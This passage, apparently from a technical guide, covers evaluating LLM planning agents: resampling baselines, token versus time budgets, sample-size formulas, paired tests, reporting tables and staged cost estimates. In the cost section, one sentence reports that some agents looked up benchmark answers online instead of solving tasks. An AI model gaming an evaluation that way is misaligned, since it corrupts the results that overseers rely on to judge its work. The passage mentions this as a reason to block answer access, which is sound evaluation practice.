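The first attempt in the resampling arm is also a one-shot result, so one-shot prompting needs no extra runs. Resampling and feedback prompting can share that first attempt, so their results can differ only on tasks where that attempt failed. This removes some of the chance variation between them.

Leaving resampling out of a comparison can make a complicated system look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues compared three published coding agents with simple baselines on 164 programming problems. One baseline retried up to five times after a failed test, raising the temperature slightly each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

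### Equal tokens and equal time

Two arms given the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. In the earlier worked example, one attempt at a 40-action plan uses 2,600 tokens and takes 6.8 seconds, while a step-wise run uses 279,000 tokens and takes 72 seconds. Suppose each whole-plan attempt succeeds with probability 5%, independently of the others, and the step-wise run solves 60% of tasks.

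| Limit | Whole-plan attempts allowed | Solved by resampling | Solved step-wise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 279,000 tokens | 107 | 99.6% | 60% |
| 72 seconds | 10 | 40% | 60% |

Resampling solves more tasks than the step-wise arrangement when both use equal tokens but fewer when both get equal time, because most of the step-wise tokens are resent input, which adds little to the wait. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so 107 attempts would solve fewer of them than the table suggests, but the ranking could still reverse between the two comparisons. Running attempts in parallel would favour resampling in the equal-time comparison, so whoever runs the trial should state whether this is allowed.

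The builder can use one set of runs to compare the arrangements under both token and time limits. The builder sets generous limits, logs tokens and elapsed time after every call, and then calculates how many tasks each arrangement had solved at any smaller limit. Alternating between the arrangements and randomizing the task order keeps a slow hour at the provider from affecting only one of them.

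### How many tasks are enough

Suppose that one method solves 64% of tasks and another 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, using different tasks for each method, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,940 tasks

Giving both methods the same tasks reduces this number. If they disagree on a share d of the tasks and their success rates differ by δ, then

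n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With disagreement on 15% of tasks, a three-point difference needs about 1,300.

| Difference to detect | Different tasks, per arm | Same tasks, 15% disagreement | Same tasks, 30% disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64% and 67% | 3,940 | 1,300 | 2,610 |
| 64% and 69% | 1,390 | 460 | 930 |
| 64% and 74% | 330 | 110 | 230 |

A pilot of 50 to 100 tasks gives a rough estimate of d. For the final analysis, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails.

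Language models can give different answers to the same task, so repeated runs also reduce the noise. The sample-size formula of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the methods, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs on one task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. If half the variance in the 1,300-task example came from differences between runs, five runs per task would reduce the requirement to about 780 tasks, but each method would then need 3,900 runs instead of 1,300. When a generator can supply new tasks, adding tasks is a better use of the same budget than repeating runs.

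Repeated runs help more when there are few tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on a set of 164 programming problems, testing both models on the same problems and averaging many answers reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between two and four. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between tasks.

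Even with plenty of tasks, the builder should repeat part of the trial with the same arrangement and compare the two batches of runs. This tests the procedure itself, much like the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), and should give a significant difference only about one time in twenty.

Counting related tasks as independent is a common mistake that makes results look more certain than they are. A task and its renamed copies belong to one group, and the analysis should treat the group as a unit. On a reading test where questions were grouped by passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

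The other mistake is to make many comparisons without adjusting for them. Five arms form ten pairs, and dividing the 5% significance level by ten raises the number of tasks needed from 1,300 to about 2,200, so it helps to choose two or three important comparisons in advance. In the trial by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which made 20 offline comparisons on 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 points to remain significant after correction. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) handles paired, grouped and multiple comparisons.

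With caching, a large trial may cost less than its token count suggests. Running the worked example step-wise 1,300 times would use 363 million tokens and cost about $80 on Claude Haiku 4.5 or $790 on GPT-6 Astra. Longer tasks can cost far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or nearly $2 each. Some of those agents searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, so a planning trial should block access to the answers.

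### What to report

| Result | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Valid plans divided by all solvable tasks, with a 95% interval | Leaving out timeouts and unreadable answers |
| Tokens per solved task | All tokens divided by tasks solved | Averaging over successful runs only |
| Latency | The median, and the time that the slowest tenth of tasks exceed | Dropping unsolved tasks, which makes an arm that solves only easy ones look fast |
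| First failure | The first unreadable answer or illegal action in each failed attempt, or a missed goal | Recording only "failed" |
| Unsolvable tasks | The share recognised, and the share of solvable tasks wrongly called unsolvable | Combining these with the success rate |

If an arm leaves more than a tenth of the tasks unsolved, its slowest-tenth latency is "over the limit". This measure is also imprecise with only 100 tasks, because the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between the 84th and 96th fastest times.

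Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting input and output tokens as well as the price, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Cached input should have its own column. In their guidelines, Katz and colleagues also ask for the number of model calls, retries and repairs, and for the planner's exact configuration. The name "Fast Downward" alone could refer to a search for any plan or for an optimal one.

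The point at which a plan first fails can help show what to change. If most plans fail at the first action, the model may have misunderstood the rules or the names, and a clearer prompt is the easiest change to try. Failures late in long plans are a better reason than early ones to try step-wise checking. If the plans are legal but miss the goal, a solver or a progress signal might help.

### A staged system

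Using expensive methods only after cheaper ones fail often costs much less than using them on every task. Kapoor and colleagues tested this approach on programming problems, starting each with a small model and switching to larger ones when the solution failed tests. The approach was more accurate than one published agent and cost less than half as much.

For planning, suppose that 60% of tasks pass the validator at the first attempt, up to three retries rescue another 20%, and the remaining 20% go to a step-wise run. With the token counts from the worked example, the average per task is at most

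2,600 + 0.4 × 3 × 2,600 + 0.2 × 279,000 ≈ 61,500 tokens

This figure is an upper limit under these assumptions because some retries succeed before the third. It is less than a quarter of the tokens needed to run every task step-wise, and the step-wise runs account for 91% of it. Caching makes the saving in money smaller. On GPT-6 Astra, the average price falls from $0.61 to about $0.23.

The median task takes 6.8 seconds, but a task that reaches the last stage takes 99 seconds instead of 72, so a builder with a strict time limit may want fewer retries.

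A stage saves tokens on average if

its cost < share of tasks it solves × cost of the later stages it avoids

Three retries use at most 7,800 tokens, so they are worthwhile if they solve at least 3% of the tasks that reach them. By the same rule, if a task is already in PDDL, a planner should be tried before the step-wise run, because the planner uses no tokens. If the planner solved three quarters of the remaining tasks, the average would fall to about 19,700 tokens.

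The estimate of 61,500 is sensitive to several assumptions:

| Change | Average tokens per task |
| --- | --- |
| Retries rescue only 5% of all tasks | 103,000 |
| Tasks in the last stage need 80 actions instead of 40 | 197,000 |
| The model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens per whole plan and 100 per single action | 73,000 |

The second change is the most likely to matter, because tasks that have already failed four times tend to be harder and longer than average. Failed step-wise runs may also go on until they hit a limit, and unsolvable tasks pass through every stage. An unsound checker would make the system look cheaper than it is, because bad plans accepted early never reach the later stages.

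The success rate in the last stage is also likely to be lower than in a separate test of the same method. In the comparison by Göbel and colleagues, step-wise checking solved 67% of all tasks, but only 18 of the 37 (49%) that resampling had failed to solve. If it solved half of the tasks that reach the last stage here, the system would solve 90% overall, ten percentage points more than without that stage. Each additional solution would take 558,000 tokens, so a builder might prefer to report "no plan found" for those tasks or pass them to a person.
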